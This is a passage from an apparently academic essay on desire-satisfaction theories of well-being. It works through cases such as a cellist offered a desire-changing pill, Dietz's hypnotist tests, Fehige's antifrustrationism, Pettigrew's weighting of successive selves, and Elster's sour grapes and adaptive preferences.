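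Hemmerich adds an objection about desires that are already satisfied when a person forms them. Gertrude turns 80 and begins to want, for its own sake, to live past 70. On the simple score, this immediately makes her better off. She then forms the desires to live past 65, past 60 and past 55, and becomes better off each time. Hemmerich stipulates that she feels no gratitude or gladness about her age, because those feelings might be good for her in themselves. Without them, it seems absurd that she keeps becoming better off.

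Heathwood could reply that Gertrude feels no enthusiasm for what she desires, so her desire is not a genuine attraction and doesn't count. Hemmerich anticipates this and gives an example from his own life. As a schoolboy he heard of Euler's identity, a short equation connecting five basic mathematical constants, and wanted it to be true because it would be beautiful. This desire was an attraction, and it was already satisfied when he formed it. But if Heathwood is right that people take pleasure in what attracts them when they believe they have it, then the boy also felt pleasure when he learned that the equation was true, and it is no longer absurd to say that he benefited a little. The objection is therefore strongest against versions of the theory that count every kind of desire.

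Other philosophers think it is sometimes right to change what a person wants. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke imagines a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so a parent who wants her to have satisfied desires should try to interest her in painting, sport or perhaps punk music. Later the daughter wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, but her husband wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so satisfying both of them requires changing what at least one of them wants.

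Zinke asks what it is morally right to do, but her examples also bear on well-being. They support the proactive view less than they seem to, because the parent could be acting only to spare the girl years of frustration. Losing a hopeless desire might be good for her even if the new interest in painting adds nothing to her well-being.

People often have meta-preferences, such as the daughter's wish that nobody interfere with her ambition, and changing their desires might violate these. Zinke replies that a sufficiently thorough intervention would change the meta-preference first and the ambition afterwards, leaving no desire for it to violate. She finds it sensible to satisfy the desires people have and change them only when satisfying them is impossible, but she doubts that anyone who values only the total amount of satisfaction could justify this rule. The natural reasons for it concern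 autonomy or being the author of one's own preferences, not the amount of satisfaction. A defender of the reactive view would have to put the priority of existing desires into the account of well-being itself.

### Two tests with a hypnotist

Dietz argues that this is difficult, using two principles that even defenders of the reactive view should accept. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, it seems plain that getting the book would now be good for her, and that a friend who cared about her would have a reason to buy it. Dietz calls this principle Post-Acquisition Benefit. It holds that once a person has a desire, satisfying it benefits her.

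On the day before the hypnosis, a bystander knows that it will happen and can't prevent it, but he can order the book so that it arrives when she wants it. It seems plain that he would be benefiting her too, although she has no interest in French epics yet. Bystander Benefit is the principle that if a person will acquire a desire whatever a bystander does, he benefits her by making sure that it is satisfied.

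Both principles fit the idea behind the reactive view, that we help people by getting them what they want instead of changing their desires to fit what is available. The friend and the bystander take the woman's desire for the book as given. Yet if getting the book is good for her, it is natural to add it to the total good in her life, and then the hypnotist who gave her both the desire and the book has raised that total. The reactive view therefore needs a rule on which getting the book benefits her but being given the desire and the book together does not.

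Some simple restrictions on which desires count fail one of the tests. If desires with the wrong sort of cause never count, the book does the woman no good even after the hypnosis. If future desires don't count, the bystander who orders the book in advance does her no good either.

### One pill, several rules

The remaining rules are easier to compare on a single case, so we return to the cellist. She scores +2 because she lives near her sister (desire A, strength 6) but doesn't have the orchestra seat (desire B, strength 4). A pill would erase both desires and give her a passion for keeping a lighthouse on a remote island (now desire C, strength 15). The lighthouse job is open only to people who take the pill. If she takes the pill, C is satisfied immediately, but she has to move away from her sister, so she loses both desire A and its object.

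Everything depends on which desires count and on what a satisfied desire is worth. Hemmerich sets out four ways of adding up. One is the simple score, which he calls differentialism. Totalism adds up the satisfied desires and ignores the rest. Proportionalism divides the strength of the satisfied desires by the strength of all of them. Antifrustrationism, a view that Fehige proposed in 1998, counts only the frustrated ones:

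score = −(sum of the strengths of frustrated desires)

The table also includes a rule that uses the simple score but counts only desires that exist whatever the cellist chooses. It counts A and B, which she has today whether or not she later takes the pill, but not C, which exists only if she takes it. The last two rows apply Dietz's own proposal.

| Rule | Refuse the pill | Take it, if erased desires stop counting | Take it, if erased desires still count | Better choice |
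|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | +2 | +15 | +5 | Take |
| Totalism | +6 | +15 | +15 | Take |
| Proportionalism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | Take, or a tie |
| Antifrustrationism | −4 | 0 | −10 | Take, or refuse |
| Only desires that exist whatever she chooses | +2 | 0 | −10 | Refuse |
| Dietz's choice-relative rule, for the cellist as she chooses | +2 | 0 | −10 | Refuse |
| Dietz's choice-relative rule, for a bystander | +2 | +15 | +5 | Take |

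The numbers only rank the two choices within each row and can't be compared across rows, because the rules use different scales. On the simple score, the pill scores higher whether or not the cellist's old desires still count against her new life, but counting them cuts the margin from 13 points to 3.

### Fehige's way out: only frustration matters

According to Fehige's antifrustrationism, a satisfied desire is exactly as good as no desire. Peter Singer compared this to a ledger in which every new desire enters a debit and satisfying it cancels the debit. Giving Kate a desire for a red tree and then painting the tree red leaves her no better or worse off. But once she has the desire, painting the tree cancels a debit and so benefits her. The view therefore explains why the bystander benefits Kate and the hypnotist does not.

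It doesn't reliably rule out giving the cellist the pill, though. The 15 points for lighthouse-keeping don't count in the pill's favor, but the pill also removes her frustration about the orchestra. If erased desires stop counting, her score rises from −4 to 0, the best score anyone can have.

Hemmerich illustrates the problem with the example of Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free. She could try to escape through a tunnel, which would probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. Her other desires would be about equally frustrated in prison and outside. Suppose her desire for freedom has strength 10 and the tunnel works 95% of the time. On Fehige's rule, the tunnel has an expected score of −0.5 and the pill scores 0, so Beth should take the pill and stay in prison. On the simple score, the tunnel scores 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 and the pill 0, so she should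 try to escape.

An antifrustrationist could avoid this result by counting erased desires. Beth's pill would then score −10, and the cellist would do better to refuse hers. But people would also be worse off for every unmet desire they no longer have. A woman who wanted at seven to be a ballerina and lost interest at nine would still be worse off at forty for not having become one. Fehige could exclude desires that lapse as Heathwood's wish to skydive did, but someone would then have to decide whether Beth's desire for freedom lapsed in the same way.

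Antifrustrationism also seems to recommend an early, painless death to anyone with an unsatisfied desire. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, points out that theories of this kind can treat a premature death as bad when it frustrates a person's preferences or ruins her projects. But this reply works only if her desires still count after she dies. It also doesn't explain why death would be bad for a newborn, who has no projects to ruin.

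Even with that repair, Fehige's view implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better than never having been born, and that a life with one mild disappointment is worse. Fehige accepts this. Singer suggested adding a fixed amount to everyone's score, so that a life with only a little frustration would have a positive score, but he conceded that the adjustment was ad hoc. It also doesn't change which option is better for the cellist, because it adds the same number to both.

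Dietz objects to Fehige's view on different grounds. People drawn to the reactive view dislike the idea that satisfaction is worth accumulating even for someone who doesn't want it, but Fehige's view similarly treats frustration as worth avoiding even for someone who doesn't mind it. An ambitious cellist may be willing to live with frustration for the sake of the music, and Fehige's view implies that she is mistaken about her own good.

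### Judging every outcome by actual desires

Barry spoke of satisfying the wants that a person actually has. Taken literally, this suggests actualism, the view that we should judge every outcome, even those that don't happen, by the desires the person has in the outcome that actually happens. Suppose the hypnotist gives the woman her desire for *The Song of Roland* and then buys her the book. By her actual desires, owning the book is good for her, and it would have been just as good if he had bought it for her without hypnotising her. So the book benefits her and the hypnosis adds nothing, as defenders of the reactive view wanted.

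The cellist's case turns out differently because she can't have the lighthouse without taking the pill. Suppose her erased desires still count. If she takes the pill, her actual desires are A, B and C. Judged by these desires, her life on the island scores 15 − 6 − 4 = +5, and the life she turned down scores 6 − 4 − 15 = −13, because it has no lighthouse. If she refuses the pill, her actual desires are only A and B.

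| What she does | Desires that count | Score for taking the pill | Score for refusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the pill | A, B and C | +5 | −13 |
| Refuses the pill | A and B | −10 | +2 |

Whether or not she takes the pill, she can truly say afterwards that the alternative would have been worse. This may accurately describe how people regard the large decisions in their lives, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to take the pill.

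If she would have the lighthouse job either way, and would have to leave her sister only if she took the pill, then after taking it she would still score her actual life at +5, but she would score the life without the pill at 6 − 4 + 15 = 17, so she ought to regret taking it. Dietz finds this sort of comparison incredible. Without the pill she would have had a lighthouse she cared nothing about, and it is hard to see how that could have made her so well off. Eden Lin gives an extreme version, in which actualism can imply that a person would have flourished in a life where she got nothing she wanted in that life, because she would have got what she wants in her actual life.

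Another, simpler problem for actualism is that the hypnotist can foresee that the woman will receive a benefit if he acts and won't if he does nothing. Under actualism, he can't say that the hypnosis made her better off than she would have been with the book alone, but he can still offer hypnosis and the book together as a way to give people benefits.

### A benefit for the bystander but not for the hypnotist

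Dietz thinks a rule that combines the two tests with the reactive view has to give different answers to different people. The hypnotist, unlike the bystander, can decide whether the woman will want the book. So Dietz proposes a choice-relative rule: from the perspective of someone judging at a given time, satisfying a desire benefits a person only if whether the desire exists doesn't depend on what the judge does at that time.

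Before the hypnotist acts, the desire doesn't count for him, so he can't credit himself with a benefit. It does count for the bystander, who therefore does good by ordering the book. The next morning, the hypnotist can no longer affect whether she has the desire, so from then on it counts for him too. The rule passes both tests and also implies that the cellist shouldn't count the lighthouse when deciding whether to take the pill.

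This requires treating A as a single desire that the cellist has now and will either keep or lose. A stricter reader might treat each day's desire as separate. Whether she wants to live near her sister next year depends on whether she takes the pill today, so the rule would exclude next year's desire along with C and give her no reason to refuse the pill. To avoid that result, Dietz's rule needs to keep counting a desire that already exists, even when the person judging can end it.

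Dietz doesn't recommend the rule. Its main drawback is that a person's life can go well or badly only relative to somebody at some time. We influence the desires of our friends and children much more than those of strangers. A mother and a stranger could know every fact about a boy's life, disagree about how well it would go if he took up the violin, and both be right, because she could get him interested in it and the stranger couldn't. The mother's answer could also change when he left home.

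The rule also protects the reactive view only while the choice is open. An hour after the hypnosis, the hypnotist can correctly judge that he made the woman better off. A spectator can make that judgement from the start, which is why the last row of the table favours the cellist's pill. If the woman knows about the hypnosis in advance but has no control over it, she is in the spectator's position, so she should look forward to it as a benefit while the hypnotist should see no benefit in it. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism, because the hypnotist has to set aside the woman's judgement about her own well-being.

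Dietz's rule limits when satisfied desires benefit a person, but it doesn't cover when frustrated desires harm them. If the rule also excluded new frustrated desires, the hypnotist could see no harm, while deciding, in giving the woman an incurable longing to visit a city that no longer exists. If it doesn't exclude them, it treats new frustrated desires differently from new satisfied ones, and that asymmetry still needs a justification.

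### Preference-affecting views and their price

Philosophers have since developed Barry's slogan into a family of preference-affecting views. These views treat desires much as Narveson treated people. It is good to satisfy desires that exist, but there is no reason to create satisfied desires for their own sake. *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* states the principle in terms of interests, which give us reasons to satisfy them but no reason to bring them into existence. The views differ over which desires count. One could count only present desires, or only those that will exist whatever we choose. One could also let desires that depend on our choice count in some ways, for example when they would be frustrated.

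The moral idea behind these views is that we should treat people as they want to be treated. Suppose we force Arneson to take his pill. He is glad afterwards, but we acted against his wishes when we did it. If we leave him alone, we treat him as he wishes throughout his life, and the television enthusiast who would have thanked us never exists to complain that we neglected his point of view.

But should we ask the man he is now or the man he will become? If only his wishes at the moment of decision matter, we would have to ignore changes that will happen anyway, such as a young man's later interest in having a pension. If we ask instead what he will want if we do nothing, then, strangely, we seem to have no reason to warn him when he is about to swallow the pill by mistake, thinking it is a sweet, because he will soon be delighted with television. Counting both his present and future desires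 would give us a reason to warn him, but the strength of the new desires could again outweigh his marriage.

New hobbies are also a problem for preference-affecting views. A defender can plausibly say that a child who takes to the piano was already disposed to enjoy it, and that her parents discovered a taste instead of creating one. But Arneson is also disposed to love television if given the right pill, so the defender must distinguish a person's own dispositions from reactions that a drug could produce in almost anyone.

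The view that there is no reason to create satisfied desires for their own sake is harder to accept when applied to the future as a whole than to single lives. It implies that there is also no reason to create people who would have such desires. The happy lives that human extinction would prevent are then no loss in themselves, although extinction could still be terrible for the people alive when it happened. Some readers will accept this, and others will take it as a reason to return to the proactive view.

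A hybrid view gives some weight to total satisfaction and some extra weight to the desires a person already has, so a pill must offer a substantial gain to be worth taking. Suppose that erased desires still count and that the two weights are equal. The cellist's total score rises by 3 points if she takes her pill, from +2 to +5, but the score for her existing desires falls by 12, from +2 to −10. The sum of these changes is −9, so she should refuse. She should take the pill only if the new desire has a strength above 24, whereas the simple score requires only a strength above 12.

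On the hybrid view, a new hobby can benefit a person and recovery can benefit Anna, because neither requires giving up much that they already want. The view also explains why most people feel that the cellist's pill is a bad trade. But a strong enough passion for lighthouses would justify leaving her sister, and how strong it must be depends on how much extra weight her existing desires get. The threshold is 24 if her existing desires and the total get equal weight and 36 if her existing desires get twice the weight of the total, and the view doesn't determine which is right.

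## Should a change of desires be judged by the old desires or the new ones?

The hybrid view gives extra weight to the desires the cellist has on the day she chooses. But if she took the pill, she would lose those desires that day and might live with the new ones for forty years, so it isn't obvious why the old ones should count for more. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a prudent person as someone who acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want, and who also makes himself want what he gets whenever he can. Such a person tries to create the best life his circumstances allow. But a person whose desires change has more than one set of standards, so Bricker then has to ask which set we should use to judge which life is best.

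### Why neither answer works alone

Forrester argues in *The Desire Machine* that if we judge a change of desires by the desires a person had before it, almost every change looks like a mistake. Someone who wants coffee tends to make some. If she stopped wanting it, she would stop making it, so losing the desire would be bad by the standard of her present desire. The same reasoning applies to any desire that moves people to act, including childhood ones. By this standard, a girl who longs to be an astronaut should dread becoming a woman who would rather be an accountant, and growing up would be a series of losses.

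A change of desires can be good even by the standard of the old desires, because people often want to change. A smoker wants to stop craving cigarettes, and a seven-year-old may want to like whatever her older sister likes. But a change can meet that standard only if the person already sees the point of it, and a seven-year-old doesn't see the point of much that adults care about.

Judging by the later desires avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose a woman could take up either of two ambitions, going to Mars or woodworking. Whichever she adopts, she will then rank its fulfilment above the other's, so her later desires can't break the tie. Ease of satisfaction could break it, since she can do woodworking in her garage and will almost certainly never reach Mars. But Forrester points out that if easier desires are better, desires that are already satisfied are best, and she should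 use the desire machine instead.

Our reactions to ordinary cases don't consistently favour the earlier or the later desires. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines wanting to spend five minutes on social media, knowing that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty and that his original preference will return when he logs off. Most people side with the earlier preference. He also imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He prefers his current life, in which he has close friends and helps to run an evening club for disabled adults, but if he adopted he would come to love the child and prefer parenthood. Here the earlier preference seems to have much less authority. One obvious difference is that the wish to stay online is gone within half an hour, whereas the love of the child lasts. If that explains our reactions, it is harder to argue that Arneson should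 refuse his pill, because its effects last too.

### Present desires and ideal desires

Some philosophers would count only the desires a person has at the moment of choice. This has some appeal as a theory of rational choice, since it is odd to tell people to pursue goals they have given up or haven't yet adopted, but it fails as a theory of well-being. On this view, a man of 25 who doesn't care about his old age could spend everything he earns and lose nothing, although at 70 he will badly want food and heating. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood, 2006) gives another example, in which Heathwood wants pushpin, a simple children's game, for one more day and will want poetry for the rest of his life after that. Giving him pushpin permanently instead of poetry would not make him better off.

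A defender of judging by the old desires could reply that most people of 25 care how they will live at 70, so their present desires already take account of the later ones. But then a pension is good for a young man only if he happens to care about his future. The reply also fails for people who look down on what they will become. A man devoted to his work might despise the angler he expects to become in retirement, and save less so that the angler can't afford a boat, but the angler still seems worse off without one.

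Heathwood solves these cases with his concurrence requirement, which counts a desire only if the person has it when it is satisfied. If someone has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party but comes to prefer easy listening a week beforehand, we should play easy listening. The requirement gives sensible results for the party, the poetry and the pension. It also supports taking Arneson's pill, because the pill's effects never fade.

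Other desire theorists count only ideal desires, meaning those a person would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that economists are justified in relying on theories of this kind. Such theories can handle the case of someone who wants to drink from a river because she doesn't know it is polluted, but not the case of the pill, because, as Heathwood observes, a fully informed person can coherently change what he wants for its own sake. Given all the facts, Arneson wants to stay with Sam before he takes the pill and wants to go on reading science afterwards. Neither desire rests on a mistake that more information would correct, so we still have to choose which informed desire to follow.

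An idealiser could hope that the two men would agree if they had enough information. But if everyone who saw the facts clearly ended up wanting the same things, the natural explanation would be that those things are worth wanting, and that explanation belongs to the objective-list theory.

### Do Arneson's own desires rule out the pill?

On Parfit's theory of global desires, what a person wants for her life as a whole determines what is good for her. Plant (2020), in *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, argues that this theory is indistinguishable from the life-satisfaction theories popular among social scientists, and that these are the only accounts on which individuals decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. But the pill changes Arneson's global desires along with his other desires, so his answers to a survey taken afterwards would count in its favour. His global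 desires rule out the pill only if we use the ones he had before taking it, and judging by old desires is also what made growing up look like a loss.

*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) suggests that the objection to the pill may lie in desires the stories don't mention. Readers imagine themselves as Faith, the pilot who could take a pill instead of becoming an astronaut, and assume that she would want what they would want. Yu suggests three such desires: to keep the desires that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind by artificial means, and to live a meaningful life. Desires like these are ordinary. A lifelong Red Sox fan, for example, wants to go on caring whether the team wins, and Yu thinks that most people with a mental illness would prefer talking therapy to an equally effective drug without side effects.

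One such desire breaks the tie between Faith's options. Yu gives her ambition a strength of 5 and a hidden desire to keep that ambition a strength of 3. Becoming an astronaut satisfies both desires and scores 8. Taking the pill gives her a satisfied desire of strength 5 to be a pilot but frustrates the hidden desire, so it scores 5 − 3 = 2. A different pill might also give her a "counter-desire" of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, but that would raise the score only to 5. The options tie only when the counter-desire has strength 6. Yu accepts that neither option would then be more prudent, although Faith might still have reason to refuse the pill out of self-respect.

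These sums assume that the hidden desire counts against the pill even if the pill erases it. If erased desires stop counting, a counter-desire of strength 3 is already enough for a tie, at 8 points each. Yu also has to accept that Faith has no reason to refuse the pill if she has no hidden desires about it. Yu compares her to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could be switched to wanting vanilla. If the child doesn't care how her tastes change, she does equally well either way. Yu suspects that we resist the comparison because we can't really believe that an ambitious pilot would have no hidden desires about the pill.

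Dorsey draws a different conclusion from Faith's story. As Yu explains it, he ranks the things that would be good for Faith by how strongly she wants them now, and bases her prudential reasons on that ranking rather than on the total well-being each option would give her. Her ranking includes being an astronaut but not being a pilot, so she should take the tests even if the pill would leave her equally well off. On this view, Faith has no prudential reason for or against changing the ranking itself.

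That last claim is hard to accept. Yu describes a man who badly wants to be taller. Nothing can make him taller, but he would be much better off if he could come to want exactly the height he has. It seems obvious that he has some self-interested reason to change his desire. Dorsey could answer that the man also wants to stop feeling frustrated, and that this desire is already in his ranking. That answer works for most real people, but it makes the man's reason depend on a second desire that he might not have. Dorsey's view is about reasons, so it doesn't challenge what the desire theory implies about how well off people are after taking pills.

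The story in which Arneson wakes up wanting only to read science comes from St. Jules's essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*. St. Jules designed it to resist objections like Parfit's and Yu's, and stipulates that the pill raises Arneson's well-being on every subjective measure. If someone points to Arneson's hidden desire to stay loyal to Sam, we can count that desire too and make his new passion for science strong enough to outweigh it. The same reply works against any finite bonus for the old desires. It doesn't work against Dorsey's view, because Dorsey doesn't base Arneson's reasons on future satisfaction at all.

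### Giving each self a say

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if he marries and prefer being married if he stays single. Bykvist proposes counting only how the person would feel about each life while leading it. On this view, he should marry if, once married, he would want to be married more than he would want to be single if he stayed single.

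Bykvist's rule can go against a preference that all the possible selves share. Suppose a man will think marriage the better option whether or not he marries. If he marries, he will hate his life and think that being single would have been even worse. If he stays single, he will love his life and think that marriage would have been better still. The rule favours staying single, and it is hard to disagree. But it also favours the desire machine, since nobody wants her own life more than a person who wants everything that happens in it.

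Pettigrew prefers a compromise. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, and proposes that whoever is deciding should value each outcome by a weighted average of how much the past, present and future selves value it. The future selves counted for an option are those who would exist if the person chose it.

Suppose that Arneson now rates his current life 8 and life after the pill 2, and that the man he would become rates life after the pill 9. If Arneson refuses, his values stay the same and his current life scores 8. If he takes the pill, and his old self has weight *w*, the new life scores

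2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

This is more than 8 only if *w* is below 1/7, so he should refuse even if his old self gets only 15% of the weight. The table compares this rule with the others, with the added assumption that the new self would rate the old life 3.

| Whose ratings count | Current life | Life after the pill | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old self's | 8 | 2 | Refuse |
| The new self's | 3 | 9 | Take |
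| Those of whoever leads each life (Bykvist) | 8 | 9 | Take |
| Weighted average, *w* = 1/2 | 8 | 5.5 | Refuse |
| Weighted average, *w* = 1/10 | 8 | 8.3 | Take |

The answer now depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew leaves open whether the present self should get more than the others, and whether past selves should get any. One could weight each self by how long it lasts. If Arneson had held his present values for ten years and would live for forty more after the pill, his old self would get a weight of 1/5 and he should refuse. If he had held them for only five years, the weight would be 1/9 and he should take the pill. It seems wrong that his marriage should depend on whether he has held his values for ten years or five.

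Pettigrew has also suggested giving more weight to future selves who share more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values. This better protects the marriage in Arneson's example, because the man who wakes up after the pill shares few of the values he had before. But this weighting also makes it harder to justify large changes that people later think were good for them, such as becoming a parent. Engineers face a similar choice of weights when a system they build can change its users' preferences.

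The arithmetic also assumes that the two selves use the same scale, so that 8 from one means as much as 8 from the other. Standard decision theory doesn't supply such a scale, because it derives a person's utilities from his choices, and doubling all his utilities wouldn't change what he chooses. If we double the new self's numbers, he rates life after the pill 18, and Arneson should take the pill whenever *w* is below 5/8 rather than 1/7, though neither self's preferences have changed. Bykvist's rule needs a shared scale too, because it compares one self's 9 with another's 8.

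### When people change their minds about what to want

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, constructs a scale for comparing welfare but argues that the problem of which desires to judge by remains. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school, where he would lose his interest in art, acquire a banker's values and then have a successful career. Voorhoeve measures Paul's "extended preferences", which cover both his situation and the values he has in it, and so include his meta-preferences, or preferences about what to value. Meta-preferences matter because being committed to something involves wanting to stay committed. For example, an artist wants to keep his appreciation of art, and a loving partner tries to keep the love alive.

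On Voorhoeve's scale, the best combination of situation and values scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For Paul the artist, the best is being a successful artist with an artist's values, and the worst is being a struggling artist with a banker's values. His actual life scores 0.8, because he would be indifferent between keeping it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. He gives 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's values, but the banker he would become gives that life a 1.

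If we measure Paul's welfare by the preferences he has at each time, business school raises it from 0.8 to 1. Anything that helped him keep his love of art would then be worth less to him than whatever turned him into a banker, although he cares a great deal about staying an artist. If we use the artist's preferences throughout, we judge a contented banker by values he no longer holds, and we have to say he would be better off turning back into a struggling artist.

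Voorhoeve thinks that averaging combines the faults of both methods. Suppose we weight Paul's preferences by time, and he has been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten. Evening classes in art appreciation could then improve his welfare even though he now sees no value in them. Averaging makes the conflict less severe, but Paul would not recognise the result as his own view at any point in his life.

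A change of taste causes no such trouble when something deeper stays fixed. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and whose favourite dinner changes from fish to steak. Both before and after the change, she can judge every option by how much pleasure it would give her. Meta-preferences may not provide a similar fixed point for people like Paul because, as Pettigrew notes, they often change along with the preferences they are about. The man who adopts comes to love the child and to prefer being someone who loves the child.

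Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for another measure of welfare, and suggests a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, developing one's abilities and success in one's main endeavours. The list would include whatever helps people to keep or develop the values they want to have. Critics usually object that such lists don't fully respect each person's view of her own good. Voorhoeve replies that all measures based on preferences also fail to do this once people's extended preferences change.

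He is looking for a public standard of justice that people who disagree about how to live can all accept. A desire theorist could agree that preferences make a poor public standard and still hold that Paul's well-being at any time depends on what he wants at that time. She would then have to accept that business school is good for Paul and that Arneson's pill is good for Arneson. The scale is also open to dispute, because every self's best outcome gets a 1, so a half-hearted banker at the top of his profession counts as no less fulfilled than a passionate artist at the top of his.

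### If a friend swallows the pill by accident

Perhaps no fair scale exists, and Arneson's two lives are incomparable, meaning that neither is better for him and they are not equally good. If two lives are equal, a small improvement to one, such as an extra week's holiday every year, makes it better, whereas incomparable lives can remain incomparable after such an improvement. Suppose a friend has swallowed the pill by accident. If his two lives are incomparable, we have no reason, for his sake, either to look for an antidote or to keep one from him.

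The sadness that most people would feel for the friend counts against incomparability. A defender could reply that people are sad about a definite loss, his love for Sam, and have no settled view about his life as a whole. People can mourn a country they have left without believing that they would have been better off staying. But incomparability must have limits. If the pill had left the friend in constant pain, people would readily say that his life was worse. If a large enough loss can settle the comparison, perhaps a large enough gain can too.

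Asking the friend who took the pill whether the change was good for him would not help much, because we would expect him to be glad of it either way. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a reluctant man into adopting a child. When the man finds out, he is glad the government did it, because by then he loves the child. The friend would be glad of his accident for a similar reason.

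A more drastic reply is that the friend no longer exists. In that case the accident killed him, and we should grieve for him however happy the man who now reads science is. Giving an antidote would then end one person's life to bring another back.

Since the pill leaves his memories and temperament intact, he has more plausibly survived in part. Suppose we multiply the value of his new life by the fraction of him that remains. With the earlier numbers, the pill leaves him better off only if 9 times that fraction is more than 8, so more than eight-ninths of him must survive. We should therefore be sorry for a friend who loses a fifth of himself by taking the pill, but pleased if he loses only a twentieth.

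But the same discount applies to growing up. A woman of forty has few of the desires she had at five, so the girl would have had little to gain from becoming an adult. The difference might be that the girl changed gradually, staying closely connected to herself from each year to the next, while the pill works at once. If so, a slow-release pill that took thirty-five years to turn Arneson from Sam to science should be harmless. Anyone who would still keep it from a friend must be objecting to something other than a loss of identity.

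## Does it matter for well-being how a desire was formed?

A slow-release pill gives the friend no more say over his new desires than a fast one, and people may be objecting to that lack of say. On this explanation, it matters for well-being whether a desire is autonomously formed, which means that it came about through the person's own reflection and choice and not through a process that bypassed them. In the strong form of this autonomy argument, only autonomously formed desires count towards well-being, while in the weak form they count for more than other desires.

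Desire theorists have good reason to like this argument. Their theory doesn't allow them to rank television below philosophy, and the argument lets them reject the pills without doing so. It puts no limit on what people may want, provided they came to want it in the right way.

### Putting a weight on autonomy

The weak form needs one change to the simple score. Give each satisfied desire a weight *a* between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the person formed the desire fully autonomously and 0 means that she had no part in forming it:

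score = sum, over satisfied desires, of (*a* × strength) − sum of the strengths of frustrated desires

On the strong form, *a* is always either 1 or 0.

Take the cellist whom a pill would turn into a lighthouse keeper. Refusing the pill leaves her at 6 − 4 = +2, if we treat her attachment to her sister as fully autonomous. Taking it adds a satisfied desire of strength 15 and costs her 10, so her score on the island is

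15*a* − 10

which is more than 2 only if *a* is above 0.8. A passion for lighthouses that was only half her own would leave her at −2.5.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that erased desires still count. If they stop counting, the pill scores 15*a*, and she should take it whenever *a* is above about 0.13. A discount for lack of autonomy also has the same weakness as Forrester's discount for unfitting desires, since a pill that creates a strong enough desire overcomes it. With *a* at 0.5, a passion of strength 25 would justify leaving her sister. Only a weight of zero rules out every pill, so anyone who wants that result has to say exactly which desires get zero weight and why.

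### The fox and the grapes

Much of the debate about this goes back to Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. In the fable behind the title, a fox can't reach some grapes, declares them sour and stops wanting them. He now has an adaptive preference, one formed in response to a limit on a person's options. He has learned nothing new about the grapes, and he doesn't realise that he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them.

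Elster thought that changes like the fox's were bad for autonomy, and he reserved the word "adaptive" for such unconscious changes. He approved of what he called character planning, in which a person sees that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her desires to fit them. After enough failed auditions, the cellist might find herself saying that orchestral players are bored hacks and that she never really wanted to join them. Or she might admit that she would have loved the job, and deliberately work at her teaching until she cares about it for its own sake. Elster noticed that people who adapt unconsciously tend to devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to, while planners tend to place more value on what they can have.

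Still, in both cases the limit on her options explains what she ends up wanting. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never says clearly what separates unconscious adaptation from deliberate planning. Elster calls unconscious adaptation a purely causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. He also says that it happens without the person's awareness, but so does the process of getting hungry, which nobody thinks undermines autonomy. Finally, he suggests that "drives" shape the fox's preferences whereas meta-preferences shape the planner's, which brings him close to an influential theory of autonomy.

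### Endorsing what one wants

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed a theory in the 1970s and 1980s that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it on reflection. By this standard, the cellist's love of teaching is her own if she wanted to love it, but a smoker's craving for cigarettes is not fully hers if she wishes she didn't have it.

Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's counterexample to the endorsement theory, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be the sort of wife who has no such rebellious feelings. On the endorsement theory, she would become more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Most people would say that the reluctance is her own and that the wish to be obedient came from outside her. Colburn adds that this wish could itself be a case of sour grapes, if she came to value obedience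 because her society offered so little to independent women. A meta-preference therefore needs an acceptable origin as much as any other preference does, and the endorsement theory has no account of which origins are acceptable.

Pettigrew also questions when a person must endorse a desire for it to count as autonomous. If it is enough to endorse the desire while you have it, a contented addict is autonomous, and so is Arneson watching television. If you must have endorsed it beforehand, someone who reluctantly adopts a child and comes to love it fails the test. Neither answer helps the autonomy argument much. The second gives the adoptive parent's love a weight of 0, while the first gives a weight of 1 to the desires created by the pills that trouble desire theorists, because those pills also change people's meta-preferences.

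### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn takes autonomy to be deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision. This doesn't require deliberation. A woman with gifts for both genetics and the piano may go into cancer research without ever weighing it against music, and it is enough that she would judge the research valuable if asked. But her judgement must also be independent, which Colburn tests by asking whether it was covertly influenced. An influence is covert if it can explain what a person wants only when it stays hidden from her.

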